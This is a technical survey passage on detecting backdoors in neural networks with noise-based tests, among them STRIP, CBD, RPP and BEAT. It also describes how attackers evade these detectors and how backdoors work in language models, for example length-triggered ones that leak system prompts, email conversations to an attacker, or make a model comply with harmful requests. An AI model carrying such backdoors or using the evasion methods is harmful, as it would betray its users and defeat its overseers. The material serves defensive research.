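Researchers first studied instability alarms as a defence against adversarial examples, which need no backdoor. A simple attack adjusts the pixels until the label changes and then stops, so the altered image is just across a class boundary. Random noise tends to push it back across, while a genuine image usually lies deeper inside its own class and keeps its label.

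Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019) built a detector on this difference in *The Odds Are Odd*. The detector adds noise to the input and checks whether the model's scores shift from the predicted class towards another, which is probably the true class. On CIFAR-10 it caught 99% of adversarial examples while flagging 1% of clean images.

An attacker can get around this by continuing to alter the input after the label has changed. This produces a confident adversarial example, which lies so far inside the wrong class that noise rarely changes its label. Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran (2019), in *Are Odds Really Odd?*, designed adversarial examples whose class scores resembled those of genuine images. The detection rate fell below 2.2%, even when they allowed 5% false alarms.

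In *A New Defense Against Adversarial Images*, Hu, Yu and colleagues (2019) tried to catch inputs that withstand noise by testing for two properties at once. They argued that a genuine image keeps its predicted class under random noise, but that a deliberate search quickly finds a change that alters it. An adversarial example near a decision boundary should fail the noise test, while the search should take too long on one deep inside the wrong class.

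This combination failed too. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) got around thirteen published defences, including both of these, although their designers had tried to test them against informed attackers. Noise tests therefore catch attackers who stop at the boundary, but not those who know about the test.

Backdoor attackers can evade an alarm that flags unstable predictions even more easily, because ordinary training already makes triggers resistant to noise. The word trigger that worked among random words is an example. Used alone, such an alarm would probably miss the simplest *BadNets* sticker, the trigger STRIP catches most easily.

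### Noise invariance

An instability alarm can still be useful against triggers that consist of faint changes spread over the whole image. Fu, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2023), in *Differential Analysis of Triggers and Benign Features for Black-Box DNN Backdoor Detection*, designed one for this purpose. They call the measure noise invariance. For an input $z$ and random noise patterns $\epsilon_1, \dots, \epsilon_n$, it is the share of noisy copies that keep the input's original label:

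$$\text{Inv} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\{f(z) = f(z+\epsilon_i)\}$$

Here $f$ is the model's predicted label and $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 when the two labels match and 0 otherwise. SCALE-UP uses the same agreement score, but Fu and colleagues expect a *low* value for a triggered input, because noise can break a subtle trigger without hiding the object in the picture.

In tests of WaNet, a warping trigger, on German traffic signs, the invariance of clean images (how consistently they kept their predicted label) fell steadily as noise increased, while that of triggered images fell at first and then rose again. A triggered image stands out under weak or moderate noise because its label changes too easily, but under strong noise the gap shrinks and can reverse. A defender who picked one strong noise level and flagged low invariance could therefore flag the clean images instead.

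Fu and colleagues do not explain the rise, but it may be due to the makeup of their training data. A model given little except noise may default to one class that was common in training. By their figures, the training set contained about 5,300 triggered images with the attacker's label, compared with about 820 clean images in a typical class, so the attacker's class was a likely default. Under heavy noise, a triggered image that had briefly lost the attacker's label would regain it, while most clean images would permanently lose their correct labels.

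The detector uses 16 noise levels instead of a single one, so each input gets a profile of 16 invariance values. An outlier detector compares this profile with those of 30 clean images. Although instability inspired the measure, the test responds to any unusual profile, so it can also flag an input for being too stable.

Four other measures paste regions of the input into clean images, or the reverse, and check which label the model predicts. These work best for triggers confined to one part of the image. The table gives the AUROC with and without noise invariance for three triggers that are not confined in this way.

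| Trigger | STRIP | Four pasting measures | All five measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| WaNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.510 | 0.508 | 0.924 |
| WaNet, GTSRB | 0.424 | 0.746 | 0.992 |
| Invisible trigger, ImageNet subset | 0.875 | 0.835 | 0.984 |

On CIFAR-10, the whole improvement over guessing comes from adding the noise test. But with 30 copies at each of 16 levels, measuring noise invariance takes 480 model runs per input, and the pasting measures take another 960, compared with 10 to 100 for STRIP.

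### A guarantee for catching robust triggers

A trigger that resists noise is easier for a defender to detect by looking for stability. Xiang, Xiong and Li proved this as a theorem in *CBD* (2023). Their certified backdoor detector tests a whole model rather than single inputs, using only clean images.

The defender takes one clean image from each of the model's $K$ classes and makes many copies of it, 1,024 in the tests, each with fresh Gaussian noise. The noise shifts every pixel by an independent random amount, and its standard deviation $\sigma$ sets the typical size of the shift. For each image, the defender records the share of noisy copies that the model assigns to each label. The defender then averages the $K$ lists. Xiang and colleagues call the largest entry in the average the local dominant probability, and a high value suggests a backdoor.

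In an invented example with four classes and one image per class, a clean model labels every noisy copy correctly. Each class then has an average share of 0.25, which is also the local dominant probability. A backdoored model instead gives the attacker's label, class 4, to 40% of the noisy copies of the other three images and to all the copies of the class 4 image. The average share of class 4 is then (0.4 + 0.4 + 0.4 + 1)/4, or 0.55.

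Adding noise to a clean image can produce the attacker's label even without the trigger, because a noise-resistant trigger creates a wide region of inputs around each triggered image that the model assigns to the attacker's class. If the trigger changes the image only slightly, the clean image lies close to that region, and noise often moves it inside.

Let $\pi$ be the trigger's survival rate under the noise, taking the lowest value among the $K$ images. Let $\Delta$ be the size of the trigger, meaning the square root of the sum of its squared pixel changes, again in the worst case. The share of noisy copies of a *clean* image that get the attacker's label is then at least

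$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(\pi) - \frac{\Delta}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. This bound applies to each of the $K$ images, so it also applies to their average. If the detector raises an alarm above a threshold $s$, detection is certain when

$$\Delta < \sigma\left(\Phi^{-1}(\pi) - \Phi^{-1}(s)\right)$$

A higher survival rate makes the right side larger, so the guarantee covers bigger triggers. The table gives values calculated for $\sigma = 1$ and a threshold of 0.5.

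| Survival rate under noise | Largest trigger with guaranteed detection |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | none |
| 0.6 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 1.28 |
| 0.99 | 2.33 |
| 0.999 | 3.09 |

For comparison, a nine-pixel white square on a black background has size 3 if pixel values run from 0 to 1. At these settings, the guarantee applies only if the square survives in about 99.9% of the noisy copies.

The experiments show the same limit. Xiang and colleagues created 50 backdoors on each of four datasets, using random faint patterns no larger than 0.75. The guarantee covered up to 98% of them on GTSRB and CIFAR-10, 84% on SVHN and 40% on TinyImageNet. The detector caught 100% on GTSRB and SVHN, 98% on CIFAR-10 and 72% on TinyImageNet, exceeding the guarantee on every dataset except CIFAR-10. For *BadNets* patches on GTSRB, it caught 75% to 90%, but the guarantee covered only 5% to 15% because the patches were too large.

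The defender sets the threshold by conformal prediction, which ranks the suspect model's score against scores from clean models with the same architecture. The defender trains these reference models on a small set of clean data. Ignoring some of the highest reference scores helps catch more backdoors but weakens the guarantee on the false alarm rate. If the defender ignores a fifth of the scores, the bound on that rate approaches 24% as the number of reference models grows. In one CIFAR-10 test with that setting, the detector flagged 25% of the clean models.

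The theorem holds even when the attacker has full control over training, which is true of few other guarantees. But its conditions depend on a trigger the defender has never seen, so the defender can't check whether they hold for a particular model. A model that passes may have no backdoor, or its trigger may be too large or too fragile for the guarantee to apply. Xiang and colleagues also leave out models with several triggers or several target classes, and found that the detector does not catch the WaNet attack.

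### RPP and a certificate that points the other way

*RPP* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses stability under noise to clean a training set. The defender first trains a preliminary model on the suspicious data, so that it learns any backdoor the data contain. The defender then makes copies of each training image with added Gaussian noise, three per image in most tests, and compares the model's probabilities for the original and the copies. The score is the largest change in the probability of any class, averaged over the copies, and a low score is suspicious.

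RPP measures how much a prediction changes under noise, while STRIP measures how confident the prediction is. STRIP misses a trigger that produces low-confidence predictions because their entropy is high. If noise leaves the probabilities unchanged, the RPP score for that trigger is still zero, so RPP should be harder to fool with low confidence alone.

On a balanced version of CIFAR-10, Lin and colleagues obtained the following results.

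| Trigger | STRIP: caught | STRIP: false alarms | RPP: caught | RPP: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *BadNets* patch | 98.5% | 10.3% | 98.5% | 5.9% |
| ISSBA, a faint pattern for each image | 48.6% | 19.7% | 94.6% | 7.7% |
| WaNet, warping | 13.3% | 29.9% | 93.7% | 6.5% |

In a separate test on balanced CIFAR-10, noise with $\sigma = 1$ reduced the patch's attack success rate from 100% to 77.4%. The score can evidently still detect a trigger that fails in nearly a quarter of noisy copies, as long as predictions on clean images change even more.

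RPP detects the WaNet trigger because it is too stable under noise. This is surprising at first, because Fu and colleagues caught the same trigger by how easily noise disrupted it, and Xiang and colleagues found that it quickly fails under noise. The strength of the noise may explain the difference. RPP used a standard deviation of 1, which lies towards the strong end of the range where Fu and colleagues saw the stability of triggered images rise again. The same trigger could therefore look fragile at one noise level and resistant at another, but this remains a guess because the tests used different networks and training data.

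Lin and colleagues also present a theorem. It promises detection of every trigger whose size is at *least*

$$R = \sigma\left(\Phi^{-1}(p - \zeta) - \Phi^{-1}(\bar p)\right)$$

Here $p$ is the probability that the model gives the attacker's class on the triggered image, and $\bar p$ is an upper limit on the probability of that class when noise is added to the clean image. $\zeta$ is an upper limit on the RPP score of the triggered image, set to the detection threshold. CBD's guarantee covers triggers below a certain size, so the two certificates bound trigger size in opposite directions.

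The proof does not appear to support the promise that RPP detects every trigger at least as large as $R$. It first derives a lower bound on the score of a triggered image, and this bound falls as the trigger gets larger. It then assumes that the score is at most $\zeta$ and solves for the size. But once $\zeta$ is the threshold, that assumption means RPP has already flagged the image, so the proof shows only that a detected trigger must be at least as large as $R$.

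A trigger larger than $R$ can still escape detection. With $p = 0.99$, a threshold of 0.5, $\bar p = 0.1$ and $\sigma = 1$, the formula gives $R \approx 1.26$. Suppose a trigger of size 3 gives the attacker's class a probability of 0.99 without noise and 0.2 with it. The score is then at least 0.79, which is above the threshold, so RPP lets the image through even though the trigger is more than twice the supposedly sufficient size. The proof does support the converse, that a trigger smaller than $R$ escapes.

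The practical argument for concentrating on larger triggers is better. With only 0.3% of a balanced MNIST training set poisoned, a trigger of size 0.8 worked 14.3% of the time, and one of size 8 worked 90.5% of the time. Xiang and colleagues had to poison between 7.8% and 15.3% of the training data to make their faint random patterns work. An attacker who can contribute few images may therefore have no use for a tiny trigger, and CBD's guarantee does not help with triggers as large as size 8.

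RPP's second guarantee limits false alarms to about 6% with the usual settings, but the rate reached 31.2% in the main tests. The bound applies when the clean images used to set the threshold resemble those being inspected. When Lin and colleagues drew both from one pool of clean CIFAR-10 images, the rate stayed at or below 5.5% in 95% of trials. When they matched only the class frequencies to those of an imbalanced training set, it reached 13.7%. Different class frequencies probably account for much of the excess. Some of the rest may arise because the preliminary model was already trained on the images being inspected, which could make its predictions on them unusually stable.

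### Running both alarms

The two readings fail on opposite kinds of trigger, so a defender might use strong noise to look for stability and gentle noise to look for instability. To evade both tests, a trigger would have to survive each noise level about as often as natural features do. If the defender tested many noise levels, the attacker would have to match the survival rate of natural features at every one, and simply making the trigger stronger or weaker would no longer be enough.

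An attacker can use training to approach that curve. Lin and colleagues tested a data-only attack that made the trigger less stable under noise by teaching the model to give some noisy triggered images their correct labels. On balanced CIFAR-10, RPP still caught 90.0% of the poisoned images, compared with 98.5% for the ordinary patch. When the largest class had 200 times as many images as the others, the attack lowered the detection rate from 83.3% to 59.7% and raised false alarms from 14.3% to 26.4%.

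An attacker who controls training can move triggered scores into the normal range. Costales and colleagues did this with their MNIST backdoor, which would therefore have escaped even an extra alarm for high scores. Using several kinds of perturbation at several strengths would make normal scores harder to match, but none of the tests above measures how hard it is to match them under all the perturbations at once. The history of adversarial examples is a reason not to assume that it would be too hard.

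Every extra test also adds false alarms. If each of 16 noise levels independently flags 1% of clean inputs, together they flag about 15%. Results at neighbouring levels tend to agree, so the real figure should be lower, but it cannot fall below 1%. Fu and colleagues had this problem when they flagged every input that at least one of their five outlier detectors flagged. The false alarm rate was below 30% for most triggers, which is still too high for most uses. A final detector that combined the five results did better, with 1.23% false alarms for WaNet on traffic signs and 11.2% on CIFAR-10.

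If the total false-alarm rate stays fixed, STRIP's threshold has to drop to make room for the new alarm. By the earlier estimates, if an instability alarm takes half of a 1% false-alarm allowance, STRIP catches a traffic-sign trigger only when its survival rate is at least about 0.94, instead of 0.85. The new alarm must catch enough fragile triggers to make up for the partly resistant ones that STRIP now misses.

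Xiang and colleagues suggest using noise to disable fragile triggers instead of detecting them. They ran WaNet models on 1,024 noisy copies of each input and took a majority vote. At small noise levels the attack success rate dropped quickly, with negligible loss of accuracy. They hope that certified detection and certified protection will eventually leave every backdoor "either strong enough to be detected or weak enough to be disabled".

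By CBD's formula, with $\sigma = 1$, a threshold of 0.5 and a trigger of size 1, detection is certain only if the trigger's survival rate under noise is above 84%. But the attacker's label wins the vote whenever the survival rate is above 50%, so CBD may or may not detect a winning trigger whose rate is between those values. For a trigger of size 3, the range without guaranteed detection extends from 50% to 99.9%.

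## Text, speech, segmentation and language models

Most of the tests so far used photographs or road signs, which suit STRIP well because two images blend easily and the model returns one list of probabilities for the whole picture. For other kinds of model, the defender has to choose how to perturb the input and which outputs to measure. Either choice can break the assumption that a trigger keeps the prediction confident. In text, changing the words can delete a trigger or accidentally add one. In a model that labels every pixel, the trigger may affect only a small part of the output.

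### Text and speech classifiers

Sentences cannot be blended like images, so in their 2019 follow-up Gao and colleagues replaced a random 70% of the words in each copy with words from a clean text. They picked the replacements by TF-IDF score, which is high for words that are frequent in that text but rare elsewhere. For speech, they added a clean recording to the one under test.

The score was tested on film reviews in two classes, consumer complaints in ten, and recordings of spoken digits. The table gives the false acceptance rate (FAR), calculated over all triggered inputs, at four settings of the false rejection rate (FRR).

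| Task and network | 5% FRR | 3% FRR | 1% FRR | 0.5% FRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, overlays from both classes | 6.50% | 10.3% | 24.0% | 32.6% |
| Film reviews, overlays from the opposite class | 0.65% | 2.05% | 7.10% | 19.9% |
| Complaints, recurrent network | 1.30% | 3.50% | 19.6% | 36.9% |
| Complaints, convolutional network | 0.05% | 0.15% | 6.10% | 13.1% |
| Speech, first network | 4.05% | 5.30% | 7.10% | 9.85% |
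| Speech, second network | 4.65% | 5.45% | 7.80% | 9.35% |

The paper's abstract gives average FARs of 1.1% for text and 3.55% for speech at an FRR of 3%. The text figure leaves out the recurrent complaints network. With that network included, and using the better film review method, the three text models average 1.9%. The speech figure covers only the first network and leaves out recordings on which the trigger failed. Excluding such recordings did not change the second network's 5.45%, so most of its misses were triggers that worked on the unaltered recording.

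Drawing overlays from the opposite class helped a great deal on the film reviews. With only two classes, about half of all random overlays support the label the model has already given the review, so the prediction for a clean review stays confident. Gao and colleagues therefore ran the model first and took replacement words only from reviews with the other label. This raised the clean scores, and the threshold at an FRR of 3% rose from 0.18 to 0.29 bits.

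Even so, detection was harder in text than in images, where the same paper reports no misses at an FRR of 1% on its own models. One reason may be that replacing words can remove the trigger, whereas blending images only makes the trigger fainter. The film review trigger was seven words at fixed positions in a 100-word text. If 70 of the 100 words are replaced, all seven trigger words survive in about one in 8,000 copies, but at least one survives in about 93%. STRIP's low miss rate at the looser settings therefore suggests that the models responded to part of the trigger.

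A one-word trigger such as "cf" would survive in only 30% of the copies. By the earlier estimate, STRIP would then detect it only if the threshold were above 70% of the average clean score. On the image models, at an FRR of 1%, the threshold was between 12% and 34% of that average. The test was a fair measure of STRIP on long triggers but provides little evidence about short ones. If fewer words were replaced, a short trigger would survive in more copies, but more clean texts would also keep their original label.

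Cutting the FRR to a tenth roughly doubled the FAR on both speech networks, but raised it about 30-fold on the film reviews with the better overlays. The smaller rise on speech suggests that a few triggered recordings scored far above any reasonable threshold, perhaps because the overlay drowned out the noise that served as the trigger. Clean recordings also scored low, so the thresholds at an FRR of 3% were only 0.066 and 0.036 bits. As on the traffic-sign model, a trigger that gave the attacker's class a probability of 0.99 on every copy would score above the threshold and pass.

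### One designed word instead of many random ones

STRIP needs many copies because the defender can't know in advance how much any one overlay will disturb an input. RAP uses a single perturbation with a known effect. Yang and colleagues take a rare word and adjust only its embedding, the list of numbers that represents the word inside the model, until inserting the word into clean texts of the class being protected lowers the probability of that class by at least a chosen amount, such as 0.1, but not by much more. At run time the defender puts the word at the start of the text, runs the model again and treats a small drop in that probability as suspicious.

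In a hypothetical example, a mail filter gives a legitimate email a 0.97 probability of being "not spam", which falls to 0.80 when a particular word is added. A spam email containing a trigger gets 0.99 with or without that word.

The drop needs an upper limit because a strong enough word might also change the label of triggered texts. Earlier research had found short strings of words that change a classifier's label on almost any text, and Yang and colleagues expected some of these to work on triggered texts. They alter an embedding because existing words that lowered the probability of every clean text by a controlled amount were very hard, and sometimes impossible, to find.

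RAP inserts a word and leaves the rest of the text in place, so it avoids the deletion problem. Like RPP, it measures a change in probability instead of entropy, so low confidence alone should not cause an error. However, the defender needs access to the model's weights and a separate word for each protected class. Yang and colleagues prove that a suitable word exists under certain conditions. One condition is that the trigger works on every text outside the attacker's class, so the proof does not cover source-specific triggers.

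### The first word of a language model's answer

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and before each one it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The simplest way to apply STRIP is to compute the entropy of the probabilities for the first token of the answer for each perturbed copy, and average as before. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the maximum entropy is 16.6 bits. But if the prompt asks for one of four labels, the model should put nearly all the probability on a few tokens, and the score then behaves much like a classifier's.

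*MetaBackdoor* (Wen, Russinovich and colleagues, 2026) tested this score on a backdoor triggered by the length of the input. A language model must track each token's position to tell "dog bites man" from "man bites dog", so training can teach it to behave differently once a text is long enough. The attacker inserts no strange word, and the text can be entirely ordinary. With only 90 poisoned examples, the average attack success rate was 91%.

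The STRIP test used a four-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 with a backdoor that activates at 90 tokens or more. It scored 50 inputs at each length on this model and on a clean one. Each of the 15 perturbed copies of an input combined it with a random clean text of about 60 tokens. The second column of the table is the input length plus 60.

| Input length (tokens) | Approximate length of the copies | Clean model (bits) | Backdoored model (bits) |
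|---|---|---|---|
| 25–34 | 85–94 | 0.98 | 1.04 |
| 35–44 | 95–104 | 0.95 | 0.79 |
| 45–54 | 105–114 | 0.87 | 0.42 |
| 55–64 | 115–124 | 0.84 | 0.12 |
| 65–70 | 125–130 | 0.79 | 0.01 |

All the inputs are too short to activate the backdoor, but STRIP's added text pushes the copies past 90 tokens, so the perturbation itself lowers the score. A detector that judges single inputs would be wrong to flag any of these. An input that does carry the trigger, with 90 tokens or more, would have copies of at least 150 tokens and presumably also score near zero, so the score could not distinguish it from a clean input of 65 tokens. If the calibration set contained many clean texts of that length, the defender would have to set the threshold close to zero to avoid false alarms, and might then miss the real triggers.

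The clean model's scores also fall with input length, from 0.98 to 0.79 bits. Sixty added tokens make up about two-thirds of the perturbed copy of a 30-token input, but less than half of the copy of a 70-token input. A fixed amount of added text therefore perturbs longer inputs less and leaves them more influence over the answer, with or without a backdoor.

Wen and colleagues explain the backdoored model's results by saying that more copies activate the backdoor as they go further past the limit. Length alone doesn't quite explain the second row, where the average entropy was still 0.79 bits. Those copies should already have about 95 to 104 tokens, and in a separate test the backdoored model gave the attacker's label to every real input of 95 tokens or more. The added texts may have varied in length, or the model may have chosen the attacker's label without much confidence until the copies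 were longer. Counting the labels of individual copies would help settle this.

The experiment shows that the perturbation can activate a trigger, but it isn't a fair measure of how well STRIP detects one. It compares a backdoored model with a clean model rather than triggered inputs with clean inputs, so it gives neither an FAR nor an FRR. Adding text is also a poor perturbation for this trigger. If Wen and colleagues had replaced words, as Gao and colleagues did, the copies would have stayed about as long as the input. Nearly every copy of a long input would probably have kept the trigger, which doesn't depend on the specific words, and copies of a short clean input would have stayed below the limit.

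Triggers that need an exact length are harder for STRIP to detect. If the trigger is a length of exactly 90 tokens, adding text to a triggered input lengthens its copies to about 150 tokens and removes the trigger, while a clean 30-token input may reach 90 and activate it. Wen and colleagues argue that STRIP would lose its signal on such triggers but don't measure this. Replacing words would be less disruptive, although a replacement may use more tokens than the original word. Inputs one token away from the chosen length can partly activate the backdoor, which gives the defender a small tolerance for changes in length.

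They suggest testing directly for abrupt changes in behaviour, using texts with similar meanings and controlled lengths. The STRIP scores could also be used for this. A fall from 1.04 bits to almost zero as inputs get longer is a reason to suspect the model, though not any particular input.

Measuring only the first token can also miss a backdoor when the answer is longer than a label. In another of Wen and colleagues' attacks, the model reveals its system prompt, the hidden instructions from the developer, after a fixed opening phrase. First-token entropy should help detect that backdoor, provided clean answers don't all start with the same word. But in a third attack, the model first gives a normal reply and then adds a command to email the conversation to the attacker. It generated the command in 78% of conversations of at least 700 tokens and in 1% of those below 500. The first token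 belongs to the normal reply, so its entropy should look normal even if the trigger survives the perturbations.

### Probing for a change in refusals

Some backdoors have no fixed output. An attacker can train a model to comply with any harmful request that contains a trigger, while it still refuses harmful requests without one. The answers to triggered requests have little in common except that none is a refusal. *Probe Before You Talk* (Yi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) bases its detector, BEAT, on this change from refusal to compliance.

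STRIP adds many clean texts to the input and checks how the answer changes. BEAT instead adds the input to a fixed harmful request, called the probe, that the model reliably refuses. If the input carries a trigger, the model tends to stop refusing the probe. An ordinary question, or a harmful one without a trigger, has little effect on the refusal. The probe has to be harmful because the trigger hardly changes how the model answers a harmless request.

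The defender samples several answers to the probe alone and the same number to the probe with the input attached. A separate language model converts roughly the first ten words of each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. BEAT then pairs each answer in one set with an answer in the other so that the total distance between paired answers is as small as possible. The score is the average distance within pairs, and a high score is suspicious. For example, if all refusals were identical, a compliant answer were at a distance of 0.8 from a refusal, and the trigger broke the refusal in seven answers out of ten, the score would be 0.56.

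BEAT and STRIP both rely on the trigger still working when it is combined with other text, although the warning sign is a high score in BEAT and a low score in STRIP. An advantage of BEAT is that it needs only the text of the answers, whereas first-token entropy needs their probabilities. Yi and colleagues report an average AUROC above 0.996 for BEAT in tests of eight attacks on Llama 3.1, Mistral and GPT-3.5 Turbo.

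BEAT also detected ordinary jailbreaks, which are prompts that get an untampered model to answer requests it would normally refuse, with an average AUROC above 0.96. This is useful, but it means an alarm is not evidence of a backdoor. BEAT only detects whether a model has stopped refusing. A trigger that makes the model misclassify news stories or email a conversation may leave its answer to the probe unchanged, so BEAT's strong results don't show that it would do better than first-token entropy on those backdoors.

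### One entropy value for each pixel

A segmentation model assigns a class to every pixel, so that a driving system can distinguish road, pavement, cars and people. In *Poisoning the Pixels*, Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors that change some of these labels, for example from car to road. To apply STRIP, they calculated the entropy at every pixel and combined the values into one score per image. They tested it on 250 clean and 250 triggered images per attack. In the table, attack success is the share of targeted pixels that received the attacker's label.

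| Attack | Attack success rate | Triggered images caught | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older attack with a black line as trigger | 18.2% | 2.6% | 0.449 |
| Car labelled as person | 93.5% | 10.7% | 0.426 |
| Car labelled as road | 94.3% | 8.6% | 0.502 |
| Road labelled as car | 98.4% | 9.9% | 0.517 |
| Pavement labelled as road | 93.2% | 3.6% | 0.488 |

The older attack's low success rate makes its result hard to interpret. The other four attacks clearly worked, but STRIP detected them no better than guessing. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the small area that the attacks change, and a simple calculation supports this explanation. Suppose the score is the average entropy of all pixels, a car fills 5% of the picture, clean pixels average 0.5 bits, and the trigger reduces the entropy of the car's pixels to zero in every copy. The image's score then falls by only 0.025 bits. If clean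 images' scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1 bits, the AUROC would be about 0.57. If the score averaged only the car's pixels, it would fall by 0.5 bits.

Dilution can't easily explain the result for the attack on pavements, which often fill much more of a street scene than one car does. If it were the only problem, STRIP should have caught more of those images, but it caught fewer. The perturbation may be partly responsible, because the triggers are semi-transparent shapes and blending a second street scene over them makes them fainter still. Zhang and colleagues don't report how often the triggers survived blending, so both the choice of output and the perturbation remain possible causes.

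The test fairly assessed a simple adaptation of STRIP, but it did not cover every use of entropy on segmentation models. A defender could average the entropy within each object or class and flag an image if any region scored unusually low. This would avoid the dilution, but the defender would have to divide the permitted false alarms among the regions. One result in the study suggests that a narrower measurement can help. Another detector, Beatrix, looks for unusual patterns in a model's internal features. Scoring the features of one selected class instead of the largest class raised its AUROC on the pavement attack from 0.51 to 0.66, but hardly helped on the other attacks.

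### One word in a transcript

Speech recognition has a similar problem because its output is a sequence of words. In *GhostWord*, Nafez, Kiani Feriz and colleagues (2026) pair a burst of noise lasting about 0.4 seconds with a chosen word. When the attacker plays the noise over any word in a recording, the model writes the chosen word instead and leaves the rest of the sentence unchanged, so "denied" can become "allowed". The average attack success rate was 89.3% across English and Lithuanian and several speech models.

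If an attacker changed one word in a 20-word transcript, an unweighted average of the entropy would give that word only a twentieth of the weight. The entropy of the first word would be informative only if the attacker had changed that word. To score each word separately, a defender would have to decide which words to compare, because a second voice in the recording may add or remove words and shift the rest. A defender might instead look for a word that stays in nearly every transcript while its neighbours change.

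The trigger may not survive the overlay. Nafez and colleagues keep the noise at least 22 decibels below the speech, so it has less than 1% of the speech's power. An overlay as loud as the original speaker would be more than 100 times as powerful as the trigger, unless it was silent at that moment. The trigger has some resistance, since the attack still worked when they played it through a loudspeaker in realistic conditions, but another person talking over it is a different disturbance. A fair test would have to measure entropy at the changed word and record whether the attacker's word survived in each copy.

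### Radio signals

Salmi and Bogucka (2026), in *Physical Backdoor Attack Against Deep Learning-based Modulation Classification*, attack a model that recognises which of 11 schemes a radio transmission uses to encode its data. Their trigger is extra distortion from the transmitter's power amplifier, which distorts any part of a signal that is too strong for it. The attacker creates this distortion by slightly boosting the parts that are already almost too strong. With 5% of the training signals altered, the attack success rate was about 95%, and they report that the defences they tested failed to stop the attack.

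Radio signals add together in the air, so blending them seems natural here. The attacker also relies on this, sending an imitation of the distortion at the same time as someone else's signal. But the attacker alters only the parts of a signal within a tenth of the amplifier's limit, and by little more than that tenth. An overlay as strong as the original signal would usually change that signal by more, and so could mask the trigger.

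The model also labels each of the 160 samples in a transmitted symbol separately, and in training the attacker changes the labels of only the samples close to the limit. Averaging entropy over the whole symbol could therefore hide the trigger even if it survived blending. If clean and triggered signals had nearly the same mean entropy, the defender could not tell from the mean whether blending had destroyed the trigger or averaging had hidden it. The defender could find out by checking whether the altered samples kept the attacker's label in each blended copy.

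## Choosing and tuning the threshold

A defender who runs STRIP has clean inputs but no triggered ones, so they can directly control only the FRR. They do this by scoring the clean inputs and checking what share of them a given threshold would flag. The FAR depends on how triggered inputs score, and therefore on an attack the defender has never seen. Xian, Wang and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Unified Detection Framework for Inference-Stage Backdoor Defenses* that without an assumption about the triggered inputs, nobody can prove how many of them a detector will catch.

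The defender therefore has to set the threshold according to how many false alarms are tolerable. Gao and colleagues advise accepting a higher FRR where security matters most. The defender can estimate how much trouble the extra false alarms will cause, but cannot know how many more triggers the higher threshold will catch. Raising the threshold doesn't help against a trigger that scores almost zero on every input, because a much lower threshold would also catch it.

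### Fitting a normal distribution

Gao and colleagues calculate the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the clean scores, assume that the scores follow a normal distribution, and take the percentile that matches the chosen FRR:

$$\tau = \mu - z\sigma$$

Here $z$ is 2.33 for an FRR of 1%, 2.58 for 0.5% and 3.29 for 0.05%.

For the digit model with the square trigger, $\mu$ is 0.196 and $\sigma$ is 0.074. The threshold is then about 0.024 at an FRR of 1% and 0.005 at 0.5%. At 0.05% it is about −0.05, the negative threshold mentioned earlier, which never flags anything.

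The rule becomes unreliable before the threshold turns negative. The fitted distribution puts 0.4% of clean scores below zero, or about eight of the 2,000 clean digits in the test. Entropy can't be negative, so the true lower tail must have a different shape, which can't be inferred from the mean and standard deviation.

The threshold depends heavily on the shape of the distribution. If the scores had the same mean and standard deviation as before but their logarithms were normally distributed, the threshold at an FRR of 1% would be 0.078, more than three times as high. If the true tail is like this, STRIP's rule sets the threshold needlessly low and misses triggers. If many easily recognised digits score close to zero, the rule instead flags more clean inputs than the target FRR allows.

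The normal fit seems adequate for photographs. On the CIFAR-10 model with the small trigger, it predicts that between one and two of 2,000 clean images will score 0.029 or less, and the lowest score was 0.029.

The table gives the published thresholds in bits, with the FAR in brackets.

| Task and trigger | $\mu$ | $\sigma$ | 3% FRR | 2% FRR | 1% FRR | 0.5% FRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, square | 0.196 | 0.074 | 0.058 (0.75%) | 0.046 (1.1%) | 0.026 (1.85%) | not given |
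| MNIST, heart | 0.189 | 0.071 | not given | 0.055 (0%) | 0.0235 (0%) | 0.0057 (1.5%) |
| CIFAR-10, small | 0.97 | 0.30 | not given | 0.36 (0%) | 0.28 (0%) | 0.20 (0%) |
| CIFAR-10, large | 1.11 | 0.31 | not given | 0.46 (0%) | 0.38 (0%) | 0.30 (0%) |
| GTSRB, small | 0.53 | 0.19 | not given | 0.133 (0%) | 0.081 (0%) | 0.034 (0%) |

The FRRs are targets under the fitted distribution, not rates measured by counting flagged images. Most of the thresholds match the formula to within rounding, except for the heart trigger at 2%, where the formula gives 0.043 and the published value is 0.055. The formula gives 0.055 at 3%, so either the 2% or the 0.055 is probably wrong.

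In Gao and colleagues' table, the square trigger has an FAR of 1.85% at an FRR of 1%, which contradicts their statement that choosing this FRR "always suppresses FAR to be less than 1%". Their abstract's claim that the FAR is below 1% "overall" is correct as an average. When they compare STRIP with other detectors, they give its FAR as 0.46%, which is the average of 1.85% and three zeros.

### Counting instead of fitting

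With enough clean inputs, a defender doesn't need to assume that the scores follow a normal distribution. The simplest alternative is to set the threshold at the empirical 1% quantile of the clean scores, so that 1% of them fall below it.

A slightly more careful version comes with a guarantee. Let $\alpha$ be the FRR the defender wants and $n$ the number of inputs in the calibration set. The defender calculates

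$$k = \lfloor \alpha(n+1) \rfloor$$

where the brackets mean rounding down, and flags every input that scores below the $k$-th smallest calibration score.

This works because a new clean input, ranked by score with the $n$ old ones, is equally likely to take any of the $n+1$ places if nothing distinguishes it from them and no scores tie. It scores below the old $k$-th smallest only if it takes one of the first $k$ places, which has probability $k/(n+1)$, at most $\alpha$. This is the simplest form of conformal prediction, the method that Xiang and colleagues used to set the threshold for whole models.

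The formula also determines how much clean data a defender needs, because there is no threshold if $k$ is zero. An FRR of 1% requires at least 99 clean inputs, and 0.1% requires at least 999. The normal rule gives a threshold from any number of inputs, but it makes up for the missing data by assuming that the scores are normally distributed.

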